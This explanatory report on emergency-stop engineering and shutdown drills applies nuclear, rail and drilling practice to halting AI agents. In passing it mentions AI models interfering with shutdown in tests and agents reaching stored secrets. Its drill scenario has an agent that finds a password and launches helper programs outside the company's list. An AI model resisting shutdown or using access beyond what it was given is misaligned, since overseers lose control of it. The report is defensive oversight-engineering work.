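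A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when part of it breaks. Engineers commonly wire a stop button so that current flows through it while the machine runs, and a break in the current stops the machine. A cut wire then has the same effect as pressing the button. If current flowed only when someone pressed the button, a cut wire would disable the stop without anyone noticing.

The dead-man's device on a train applies this idea to the driver. In the simplest version, the train brakes unless the driver holds down a pedal. Stopping is the default, so it does not depend on the driver being conscious. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of the driver's legs probably kept the pedal down, and the train derailed on a curve at high speed, killing seven people. A common European design guards against this by requiring the driver to release the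 pedal briefly every 30 seconds, which an unconscious driver cannot do.

The EU regulation has similar rules for machines without a driver on board. A remote-controlled machine must stop if it does not receive a confirming signal within a set time. An autonomous mobile machine must not operate unless its remote supervision system is active. But the regulation defines this supervision as "non permanent", so the system can be active while nobody is looking at the screen.

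A company could build a dead-man's device for an AI agent by giving it credentials that expire every 15 minutes unless the company's monitoring system renews them. If the monitoring crashed, the agent would lose its access within 15 minutes. The agent must not be able to renew the credentials itself, or it could keep the device from triggering, as the driver's legs did at Waterfall.

### Why an unused stop may not work

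Unlike a motor failure, which is obvious at once, a fault in a machine's emergency stop can go unnoticed until someone needs it. A proof test is a periodic test for such hidden faults.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, and the operator tests the stop every T years and quickly repairs any fault. Right after a test, the stop works. After t years, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that number is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero to λT, just before the next test. On average, it is half of that:

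average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

"On demand" means when someone needs the stop. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the British safety regulator, uses this formula for functions needed no more than about once a year. At a rate of 0.1 hidden failures a year, the average chance that the stop fails on demand is 5% with yearly testing and about 0.4% with monthly testing. If nobody tests the stop for ten years, the chance that it has failed by then is 63%.

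Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, list the main assumptions: the test takes place under the same conditions as a real emergency, it reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes close enough.

Missing some faults can ruin the result. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, gives a formula for incomplete tests:

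average probability of failure on demand ≈ cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2

Here c is the share of hidden failures that the test can reveal, and L is the equipment's lifetime. The table uses the same failure rate as before and a lifetime of ten years.

| Test interval | Test finds every fault | Test misses 10% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 9.5% |
| One month | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The missed faults add five percentage points no matter how often the operator tests, so a complete test once a year is slightly better than a monthly test that misses one fault in ten.

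A test can also leave the stop disabled. If this happens in one test in a hundred, perhaps because a technician forgets to reconnect the stop, it will be out of action about 1% of the time for that reason alone, however often it is tested.

A second stop helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. With two independent stops, each tested yearly, the average chance that both have failed is about 0.3%. If one failure in ten disables both, Yokogawa's formula for duplicate equipment gives about 0.8%. Two buttons that depend on the same login system would both fail if that system went down.

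The constant failure rate fits a corroding valve better than software, which does not wear out. A software stop usually breaks because someone changes something around it, for example by adding servers it does not cover. If a company makes 50 such changes a year and one in 500 breaks the stop, the failure rate is still 0.1 a year, but the company knows when the stop is likely to break. It should test the stop after each change instead of waiting for a fixed date.

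### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test, and the emergency shutdown made the reactor more reactive. On 26 April 1986, plant staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators started. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that the organisers considered this an electrical test and did not coordinate it properly with the people responsible for reactor safety.

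The test slipped from the day shift to the night shift because the electricity grid needed the reactor's output. The power then fell to 30 megawatts, far below the planned 700 to 1,000. Operators raised it to 200 megawatts by pulling out many of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction, and decided to go ahead. Later calculations showed that the equivalent of eight rods remained in the core, when the rules required fifteen. The operators probably did not know this, because the instruments that calculated it were 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

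The test started at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods into the core. Three seconds later, the power had passed 530 megawatts and was still climbing. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but they jammed about halfway as the reactor broke apart.

The design of the rods caused this effect. Each absorber had a length of graphite hanging below it, and when the rod was fully raised, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so as the rod started down, the graphite displaced this water and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor's designers had known about this since it was discovered at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, reports that the chief design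 engineer told the other plants and promised changes but did not make them. People in the industry apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

Experts disagree about how much the rods contributed. The IAEA's advisers thought the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". Another explanation is that the slowing pumps let more water boil in the core, which in this type of reactor increased the power, and in some calculations the rods played only a minor role. It is also unclear why the operator pressed the button. A Soviet commission found no reactor reading that warranted it, and the plant's deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, said the staff wanted to shut the reactor down because the work was finished.

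Even if the rods played a minor part, the design violated the principle that an emergency stop must not create new hazards in any operating mode. Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when rods were fully raised and was worst at low power, which is why Rausand and Lundteigen's assumption about test conditions matters. Anyone who tests a stop on a live system also has to check that preparing for the test does not make stopping dangerous.

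### Stopping an AI system

ISO wrote its standard for machines with moving parts, but most of its requirements have a counterpart for AI. A complete stop has up to six parts, depending on what the system is doing.

| Part of the stop | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs | The model keeps choosing new actions |
| Halt the training run | The model keeps changing, and keeps acting if its training involves using tools |
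| Revoke credentials | Programs that an agent has already started keep their access |
| End spawned agents | Helpers that the agent launched carry on with its task |
| Keep evidence | Nobody can tell what happened or whether a restart is safe |
| Move dependent services to a fallback | Other systems fail because they relied on the model |

Stopping inference does less than cutting the power to a machine. If an agent has started a script that deletes files, the script will keep deleting them after inference stops. Revoking the agent's credentials is closer to cutting the power, but it may not work immediately, because some systems accept an access token until it expires. If tokens last an hour, the script might keep deleting files for most of that hour.

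An immediate stop can also do damage. If an agent loses access halfway through updating a customer database, some records may be in the new format and others in the old. A controlled stop, like category 1, would finish or undo the update before cutting access. Ordinary software outside the agent's control should carry out this stop, rather than the agent itself, because some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests. The EU regulation similarly forbids a machine from changing the limits of its own safety functions in ways that could be dangerous, even while it is learning.

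Training runs are usually easier to stop, because companies save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and saves a checkpoint every hour. Stopping just before a checkpoint wastes $20,000 of computing, and chips that sit idle during a long investigation add to the cost.

Spawned agents are harder to stop, because someone has to know that they exist. The machinery regulation requires a stop to reach linked equipment if it would be dangerous to let it run. Doing the same for AI agents requires a list of everything that is running, and the agents must not be able to edit that list. OpenAI found one more running copy six days after its staff had reported shutting everything down. Stopped agents can also come back, because the software that manages computing clusters often restarts any program that ends unexpectedly. This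 is useful when a web server crashes, but it breaks ISO's rule that a machine must stay stopped until a person resets it, so the stop has to block automatic restarts too.

Deleting the machine an agent runs on stops the agent quickly but may destroy the evidence. Responders can instead disconnect the machine from the network, freeze it, and copy its contents before deleting anything. Continuously sending logs to separate storage is better still, because responders can then stop the agent quickly and keep a record.

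The fallback takes the most preparation because other people's work may depend on the model. ISO normally expects an emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but it allows a narrower one if stopping all linked machinery would create hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The company has to build the narrower stop in advance.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models within hours, and it had no narrower stop that would have met the government's demand. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the White House. The times below come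 from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| 12 June, US Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success |
| 1 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
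| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could either switch off a model for everyone or leave it on for people the order excluded. To make a narrower stop possible, it would have needed to build an identity check before the order came.

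Customers lost the models with almost no warning. About 200 firms had access to Mythos, according to Fortune (2026), and many companies were using it to look for weaknesses in software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The signatories had an interest in getting the models back, but a stop that interrupts security work does real harm.

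Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available and would have been enough for much routine work. But a company that had chosen Mythos because weaker models could not do the job would have had to wait.

Most users waited almost three weeks. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos to return to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

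The need for the stop is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the one attack Fable had demonstrated. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

Access ended nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and more than four and a half hours after the written order. Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because the company's leaders spent part of the delay negotiating, even after the government had told them that the order was coming. The switch-off itself may have taken minutes. The episode also tested only part of a complete stop, since Anthropic had to cut off its users but not track down agents that were evading its control. To find out how long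 a complete stop takes, a company would have to time one from the command until the last agent had ended, with no negotiation under way.

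## How shutdown drills are designed

In the most demanding kind of shutdown drill, a company stops all its agents and times how long that takes. Most drills are less demanding and cover only some of the five steps, from noticing the problem to confirming that everything has stopped. A designer therefore first decides which steps people need to practise, then picks a drill that includes them.

### Kinds of drill

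The U.S. Department of Energy's *Programmatic Elements* (2007), a guide to emergency management at the department's sites, divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. Shutdown drills can usefully be divided into five kinds.

In a walk-through, people follow the procedure at the real equipment and point to each control without using it. In a tabletop exercise, they sit in a meeting room and say what they would do as a leader describes how the situation develops. In a simulator session, they work the controls of a replica. In a partial live exercise, they use the real stop mechanism on part of the system, and in a full live exercise they stop all of it.

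| Kind of drill | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Whether people know where the controls are and in what order to use them | Noticing, judging, deciding, and whether the controls work |
| Tabletop exercise | Judging and deciding | Noticing, because the leader announces the problem; carrying out; confirming |
| Simulator session | All five steps, as far as the people are concerned | Whether the real stop behaves like the replica |
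| Partial live exercise | Carrying out and confirming, for the part that stops | Whether the stop reaches everything else |
| Full live exercise | Carrying out and confirming, for the whole system | Noticing, judging and deciding, if staff know what is coming |

OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June and still advised against stopping, so a tabletop exercise about ambiguous alerts might have helped them. It would not have revealed the copy of the model that was still running after staff had reported a complete shutdown, because people around a table tend to assume that the stop reached everything. Finding such a copy requires a live exercise. However, a live exercise does not necessarily test more than a tabletop one. If managers announce that staff will stop the system at ten o'clock on Tuesday, nobody has to notice, judge or decide anything.

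The U.S. Department of Energy's *Establishing Nuclear Facility Drill Programs* (1996), a handbook for its nuclear facility contractors, recommends running drills on actual equipment during normal operation, and using other kinds of drills when conditions rule that out. In a tabletop exercise, participants should describe each action, and the drill team then tells them what the instruments would show. The team must not lead them to the right answer, which it could easily do by accident, for example by asking whether anyone wants to look at the pressure gauge. *Recommendations for Enhancements to Well Control Drills* (2019), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), also suggests walk-throughs and tabletop exercises for people who are not yet proficient.

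### One drill from start to finish

The Department of Energy's handbook includes scenarios from the department's sites. One of them, a fire at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, is a good example because the crew has to stop both a diesel generator and the reactor.

The designer first states the objective, which here is to train the shift team and evaluate its response to a fire in the diesel generator area. This is rather loose, since the department defines an objective as something specific that evaluators can measure. "Stop the burning diesel without stopping the other one" would be better, because anyone watching can see whether it happened.

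A drill scenario explains how the emergency began and what state the plant is in. For example, workers have just finished maintenance on the standby diesel and left a pile of oily rags, which catches fire. The other diesel is running, and a third is ready to take over the load. Anyone may write a scenario, but qualified staff must check that it is credible and safe, and management must approve it. The U.S. Department of Energy says a simple drill often meets its training objectives better than a complicated one.

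One drill begins when an operator sees simulated smoke. A member of the drill team waves a grey blanket to represent smoke, a red one for flames and a white one once the fire is out. In other drills the team actually opens a circuit breaker, and the scenario has to name the exact breaker. Some props also protect the plant. For example, a clear plastic gauge face with a false needle shows operators the drill's reading while the real one stays visible underneath.

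A coordinator runs the drill, controllers supply the cues, and evaluators record what people do. A safety monitor watches for real danger and can end the drill at any moment. The monitor has no other duty, because someone who also had to take notes might miss something going wrong.

The safety rules are mainly meant to keep people from confusing the drill with a real emergency. Before the fire drill, the coordinator tells the local firefighters not to come. Outside services also have to know how they will hear about a real emergency during the drill. Every drill message begins and ends with "This is a drill", and one evaluator stays in the control room to help the shift manager tell drill events from real ones.

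The designer must also mark intervention points, where the drill team steps in to prevent a harmful action. The crew is expected to stop the burning diesel by remote control, among other actions. But the remote switch stops both diesels if both are running, so the safety monitor must not let anyone use it without the coordinator's permission. The operator practises deciding to use the switch but may never press it. If this happens in every drill, operators might learn to wait for permission. The instruction is still useful, because whoever wrote it had to find out what the switch would stop.

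The drill ends normally once the emergency brigade has responded, the shift manager has notified the right people and the crew has simulated shutting down the reactor. It ends early if mistakes in the drill could breach the plant's technical limits, and the operators must then make the plant safe. In another scenario, the team may switch off a powerhouse's air compressors but must not let the instrument air pressure fall below 70 pounds per square inch.

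During restoration, staff return the running diesel to service, reset the fire system and collect the props. If someone has pulled the fire alarm, the safety monitor stays in the area as a fire watch until the system works again. In a scenario for a radioactive leak, a separate person also verifies that everything is back in place.

The critique follows immediately after the drill. It is good practice for participants to assess themselves first and for the drill team to then add whatever they missed, including faults in the drill itself. For the fire, evaluators mark seven actions yes or no, but checking that the diesel has stopped is not one of them. The plant's emergency procedure may contain its own checks, but an evaluator who used only this list would not score that last step of the shutdown.

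Corrective action depends on why people failed. If they did not know the procedure, they need training, and if the procedure was wrong, someone has to rewrite it. If a cue was confusing, the scenario needs to be fixed before it is used again. Eskom's *Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2022) requires staff at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant to formally report a missed objective by the end of the business day. The plant then tracks the correction and tests it in a later exercise to check that the problem was actually solved.

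### Practice in four fields

| Who practises | How often | What they practise | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Operating test every year, within a training cycle of at most two years | Plant shutdown every year, emergency reactor trip every two years | Plant or simulator |
| US offshore drilling crews | Every week | Sealing a well during different operations | Working rig |
| US airline captains | A check every year, plus a check or simulator course every six months | Emergencies in flight, with stall recovery every two years | Mainly simulators |
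| Google engineers | Every year, by the company's own choice | Loss of data centres, offices and key people | Live systems |

The Code of Federal Regulations lists 27 tasks and emergencies that reactor operators must practise if they apply to the plant's design. Twelve, including a loss of coolant, must be practised every year, and the other fifteen every two years. Operators can use a simulator for any they do not carry out at the plant. If they rehearse an emergency at the real control panel, they talk through each action and need not move the controls. A plant may replace the list with its own programme if the regulator approves the plant's analysis of what operators need to learn.

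The same rules require operators to work regularly at the controls. An operator who does fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Regular shifts protect the everyday knowledge that Bainbridge feared operators would lose, which an annual test alone might not protect. Inspectors from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, aim to watch some of the refresher training every quarter.

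Offshore crews hold drills far more often. Their main emergency is a kick, in which gas, oil or water flows into the well from the surrounding rock. They stop it by closing the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Well Operations and Equipment* (2016), everyone working on well operations must take part in a weekly drill, timed to minimise the risk to the work. A crew may not do the same drill twice in a row, and an inspector can order an extra one.

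These drills can end before the crew closes the valves, but the company has to record how long the crew took to be ready to use them. IOGP tells supervisors to be ready to stop the crew from closing the preventer if that would be unsafe or unwanted. If the crew does close it, someone must make sure it is open again before work resumes.

Weekly practice can still become routine. IOGP complains that many programmes rehearse the same few kicks without the complications of real ones, much as investigators criticised the Patriot crews' rote drills. It suggests adding a failure, such as a valve that fails to close while the well keeps flowing. It also recommends building drills around "trigger points", where a wrong choice can lead to serious trouble. For example, a driller might choose the shear ram, which cuts the pipe, when another valve could have sealed the well around the pipe.

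Airline captains need a proficiency check every twelve months and either a second check or a simulator course in between, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, a copy of the federal rule. The course includes at least four hours at the controls under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training Program* (1970, amended many times since). In one permitted version, a complete crew flies two flight segments with emergencies that can occur in service. Pilots practise regaining control, including a hands-on recovery from a full stall, because they cannot switch off an aircraft in flight.

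Software companies practise by fault injection, deliberately causing a failure, such as a dead server or a broken network link, to see whether people and systems cope. Google's engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006 and began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. They later began breaking live systems. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 account in Communications of the ACM, describes an annual event lasting several days, in which the organisers also kept important experts and managers from taking part.

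In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the campus. Staff elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the outage had affected a system needed to redirect them. Login systems also failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations. An AI company could make the same mistake if its responders log in through the system they have to shut down.

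Other failures had little to do with software, and a test of the servers alone would not have found them. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found the plan and called in, but the line held only 40. During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed to buy diesel but did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

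The difference between weekly and yearly practice is probably due partly to whether people have to make the stop. A reactor can shut down automatically, whereas a drilling crew usually has to spot the kick and close the well. A company that depends on people to stop its AI agents is more like the drilling rig. Its drills can also cause little disruption if most of them stop only a few agents.

### Choices and what they cost

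An unannounced drill shows whether people notice a problem and answer their phones. Every quarter, Eskom's Koeberg nuclear plant sends its standby staff a test message outside working hours, and they have 15 minutes to call back. Every two years, they must also travel to their posts. Such drills should cover hours like the early Sunday morning when OpenAI's alert of 19 July arrived. But Eskom schedules its larger exercises for dates when as many staff as possible are available. These exercises give more people practice but reveal less about how the plant would manage in a holiday week.

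Unannounced drills can also have a cry-wolf effect. If a company has one severe alert a year and holds a surprise drill every month, 12 of the 13 alerts are drills. The company can reduce this effect by requiring the same response to drills and real alerts, and by telling nobody which it is until they have decided what to do. Withholding this information conflicts with the rule of beginning every message with "This is a drill", which prevents dangerous misunderstandings at a nuclear plant. As a compromise, the company can leave the responders uninformed but warn everyone outside the team who might otherwise act.

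Repeating a familiar scenario makes the basic actions fluent, which people need before they can handle complications. But predictable practice may give pilots what Landman (2018) calls "brittle" skills, which are enough to pass the test they expect but may fail in an emergency that looks different. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues) tested whether unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios would prepare pilots better for surprises. *Unpredictable simulator training can improve pilots' responses to surprising situations in-flight* (Dolan, 2018) reported that they can. Varied drills are harder to compare with one another, so a company that wants to see whether its staff are improving should occasionally repeat one standard scenario.

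A drill on a duplicate cannot interrupt the real service, but duplicates differ from the original, sometimes in important ways. *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that a test environment's configuration may differ significantly from the live one's. Reactor simulators have the same weakness, and a federal rule reproduced on FindLaw requires plants to test a simulator's performance throughout its life. Some things are also hard to imitate. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, one pilot estimated that simulators successfully reproduce false sensations of movement only 10% to 15% of the time.

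Live drills avoid this problem but can do damage. Google's drills caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. The company therefore had a technical team review each test beforehand, required a plan for reversing it, and kept experts in a command centre to step in. If engineers already knew that a service would not survive a test, they left it running and counted it as having failed, so a service could pass only by taking the test. An AI company could sensibly copy this rule. If it knows that its shutdown mechanism does not reach certain agents, it should fix that before running a drill that would disrupt its customers.

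Whole-team drills test handovers and authority, which matter in a shutdown because the person who notices the problem may not be the one who can act on it. They can also hide the fact that someone does not know what to do, because a capable colleague steps in. Testing people one at a time exposes this but does not test handovers. Airlines do both. Each captain has to pass an individual check, and the simulator course can include a full crew. A third option, Google's method of removing the experts, tests whether the rest of the team can manage without them.

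The first cue in a drill matters as much as the rest of the scenario. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes simulator flights that used sudden, loud or threatening events to startle pilots and rare or puzzling events to surprise them. A loud alarm lets people practice acting under stress, but they don't have to notice the problem themselves. With an ambiguous sign, they have to notice and interpret it, as they would in many real failures.

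Offshore supervisors can start a drill by having someone tell the driller that a kick has occurred, or by quietly raising the float in a mud tank so that the instruments show more fluid coming back than the crew pumped down. If the driller doesn't notice the quiet cue, the crew gets no practice in the later steps, so a designer who starts with an ambiguous cue should have stronger ones ready.

### An illustration: a drill for 400 AI agents

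As an illustration, an imaginary company runs 400 AI agents that answer customers' billing questions and correct their accounts. Staff have already discussed the shutdown procedure in a tabletop exercise, so they now hold a partial live exercise, in which they stop 40 agents and simulate stopping the other 360. If the stop lasts 90 minutes, the company loses 60 agent-hours of work, instead of the 600 it would lose by stopping all 400 agents.

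The objective is to find and stop everything connected with a problem, including programs missing from the company's list of agents. In the scenario, an agent has found a password and used it to launch helpers. The drill team uses 12 ordinary scripts, with no AI model, to play the helpers. The scripts log in through accounts made for the drill, can read and change only dummy records, and do not appear on the company's list. Two restart when someone stops them. All 12 delete themselves after six hours in case the team loses track of one.

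The first cue is deliberately weak. On the last afternoon of the month, the on-call engineer's dashboard shows 15% more logins to the billing database than usual. The increase has an innocent explanation, because customers ask more questions at the end of the month. If nobody has looked into it after 30 minutes, a database administrator who knows about the drill reports an unfamiliar account. If there is still no response after another 30 minutes, a controller pages the engineer with a plain warning. The team records that nobody noticed in time, and the drill continues so people can practise the other steps.

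Staff know in advance what each of them may do without asking.

| Person | Authority |
|---|---|
| Any employee who sees a danger | Pause one agent or a group of up to 40 |
| On-call engineer | Pause all 400 agents and revoke their credentials |
| Customer service manager | Send customers to human staff, but not delay a pause |
| Restart manager, who takes no part in the stop | Approve or refuse a restart |

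A second on-call engineer, outside the drill, handles real alerts. A safety monitor watches the live service and can end the drill at once. Under the company's normal procedure, engineers announce a stop in a shared chat channel as they begin it. When the announcement appears, a controller reveals that this is a drill and limits the real stop to the group of 40. By then the engineer being tested has noticed the problem, judged it and decided to stop the system.

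The controller may speak up too late, and all 400 agents will then stop. The company should start the drill only if enough human staff are available to cope with that. It must not disable the full stop to avoid this outcome, because a real emergency could begin during the drill.

The responders then act in this order:

1. Block new launches and automatic restarts, so that the number of running agents can only fall.
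2. Pause the 40 agents. Each has up to a minute to finish or undo the change it is making to an account, after which ordinary software cuts it off.
3. Revoke the credentials of those agents and of any account that nobody recognises.
4. Send waiting customers to human staff.
5. Freeze the affected machines and copy their contents as evidence.
6. End every program that the agents or the unknown accounts started.

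The order might change in a different business. If the agents supported a hospital, for instance, staff might have to take over the agents' work before the pause.

The responders confirm that nothing is still running by comparing three records that the agents cannot edit: the cloud provider's list of running programs, the login system's list of active sessions and the database's list of connections. Access tokens at this company last 30 minutes, so the responders check again half an hour after revoking the credentials. If the block in the first step did not work, the second check should also catch the two scripts that restart.

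The drill team knows there were 52 programs to stop, the 40 agents and the 12 scripts, but the responders do not. If the responders announce that everything has stopped while a script is still running, the drill team can see the error immediately, whereas in a real incident nobody has the correct count to check against.

The restart manager now asks for a written explanation of why the agent launched helpers and how it got the password. The drill team has hidden the answer in the logs, which show that the agents' instructions were recently changed to require clearing the queue of questions by any available means. Once the responders find and correct this, they issue new credentials and start one agent, then ten, then all 40, checking the agents' actions at each stage. They switch automatic restarts back on last. The drill team deletes its scripts and accounts, and someone who did not set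 them up checks that they are gone.

The company records when each step of the stop began and ended, who made each decision and what that person knew at the time. It also notes every hint the drill team gave, because a responder who needed two hints did worse than the times alone suggest. The results of the three checks and the restart explanation go into the same file. Each fault gets an owner, a deadline and a date for testing the repair. The next drill could then start at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, with the usual engineer unreachable and a pause command that fails on ten of the agents.

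## How drills are scored and whether the practice carries over

To score a shutdown drill, an organisation first has to estimate how long people would have to act in a real emergency. A team that takes 20 minutes to stop its agents would be in time if the harm took two hours to begin, but too late if it took ten minutes.

### Time available and time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method for this, developed for fires. A fire can damage the cables that connect a reactor's control room to its valves and pumps, so operators may have to walk to the equipment and work it by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The commission's 2007 report, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, compares the time available for an action with the time required. The time available runs from the first cue for the action until the harm that follows if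 nobody acts. The time required covers working out what to do and doing it, including fetching tools, walking to the valve and checking that turning it had the right effect.

The gap between the two is easiest to interpret as a share of the time required:

margin = (time available − time required) / time required

Suppose a pump will overheat 60 minutes after a fire starts unless someone opens a valve, and the alarm sounds 10 minutes after the start. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* subtracts this kind of delay from the total time, which leaves 50 minutes. In a demonstration, a crew takes 8 minutes to work out that the valve is shut and 12 minutes to reach it, open it and check the flow. The crew therefore needs 20 minutes and has 30 to spare, a margin of 150% of the time required.

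In the NRC's terms, this shows that the action is feasible, but not yet that it is reliable. Even a crew that succeeds only once in three attempts has shown feasibility. To call the action reliable, the plant must show that different crews can repeatedly complete it in time under varying conditions. A demonstration leaves out much of what would slow crews down, so the analyst adds time for it. The causes of delay in the table come from the NRC's report, but the minutes are invented.

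| Part of the estimate | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Time in the demonstration | 20 |
| A slower crew | 6 |
| Smoke and breathing apparatus | 5 |
| A locked door or a stiff valve | 4 |
| An operator who starts on the far side of the plant | 5 |
| Total | 40 |

A slow crew in bad conditions would need 40 of the 50 minutes, leaving a margin of 10 minutes, or 25% of the time needed. If the alarm had sounded 15 minutes later, that crew would have had only 35 minutes and would have failed, even though the demonstration took 20.

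In this example the additions double the demonstrated time. An expert panel that the NRC consulted in 2004 also arrived at a factor of two, but the agency abandoned the rule that would have used it and warns analysts not to assume that it always applies. That warning is sensible because a stiff valve can delay one operator by several minutes, whereas pressing a button in the control room takes everyone about the same time.

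The NRC accepts a demonstration by one randomly chosen crew, partly because it may be impractical to test every crew within a year. For complex actions, it wants crews to take turns until all of them have done it. When the NRC proposed an earlier rule on these actions, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that no plant should get approval until all its operators had succeeded within a set time. Testing everyone would cost more, but the group had a point, because the allowance for slower crews is a guess until the plant has timed some of them.

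By the same calculation, OpenAI's response on 19 July had a margin of about −55%, because the agents read the company's stored secrets about two and a half hours after the alert and responders began stopping the evaluation runs after 5 hours 34 minutes. With OpenAI's later 30-minute rule and 35-second stop, the response would have taken about 31 minutes and the margin would have been about 380%. But the time available depends on how fast the agents work. If a newer model could reach the secrets in 20 minutes, the same 31-minute response would come too late. A company should therefore estimate the time available again for each new model, and not just compare this year's drill times with last year's.

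### The nuclear drill indicator

The NRC also keeps a public score of how well each nuclear plant performs in emergency drills. It covers three kinds of action. Staff classify the emergency on an official scale, notify state or local authorities and, if radiation may reach the public, recommend protective measures such as evacuation. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines the score as:

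drill performance = timely and accurate actions / all opportunities for such actions × 100

The calculation covers the previous two years and includes real emergencies as well as drills.

The *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (NEI, 2013), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, sets out what counts as a success. Staff have about 15 minutes for each action, and they may not put off declaring an emergency during that time in the hope of repairing the plant first. The notification form must correctly state details such as whether the plant is releasing radiation, and must be marked as a drill or a real event. If a controller prompts someone towards the right answer, the action counts as a failure. The plant must name in advance the drills it will score, and it cannot remove poor results afterwards.

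A second indicator, participation, is the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or real event in the past two years. The NRC points out that without it, a plant could coach a single team through "dress rehearsals" and score only the final drill.

| Indicator | Green: the plant corrects its own problems | White: the NRC may increase oversight | Yellow: the NRC takes specific action |
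|---|---|---|---|
| Drill performance | 90% or more | 70% to just under 90% | Under 70% |
| Participation | 80% or more | 60% to just under 80% | Under 60% |

The NRC still listed these thresholds on its website in August 2025. The 90% figure comes from exercises between 1994 and 1997. NRC staff assumed that an action had succeeded unless the inspection report mentioned a problem, and estimated that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They used the square root of the success rate, 9.7 percentage points, as the standard deviation. Subtracting it from 96% gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%.

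The NRC concedes that this calculation may not be rigorous. It isn't, because the result depends on whether one writes the percentage as 96, which has a square root of 9.8, or as 0.96, which has a square root of 0.98. The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 120 opportunities in two years, and the usual formula then gives a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

The threshold still works fairly well. A plant with a true success rate of 96% would fall below 90% by chance in about one in a thousand two-year periods. A plant with a true rate of 85% would reach Green by chance about 8% of the time. Both figures assume that failures are independent, but a confused team may make several errors in one drill.

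A plant can also be Green and still mishandle many emergencies. In a general emergency, the most serious class, the indicator counts four opportunities: classifying the emergency, reporting the classification, recommending protective measures and reporting the recommendation. If staff get each one right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they get all four right only 66% of the time. The score also leaves out shutting down the reactor, which operators practise under separate rules. An AI company that copied the indicator literally would score how well its staff report an incident, but it mainly needs to know whether they can stop the agents.

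Because the score is a percentage, a plant can raise a falling score by holding more drills. The NRC considered limiting this but decided to welcome it, since more drills mean more practice. That is reasonable as long as the extra drills are as hard as the others. An industry draft, NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), would instead count the drill objectives that a plant failed to meet in two years. One failure would still be rated Green, and two would be rated Yellow. Under that rule a plant would have a reason to hold fewer drills, because each one is another chance to fail.

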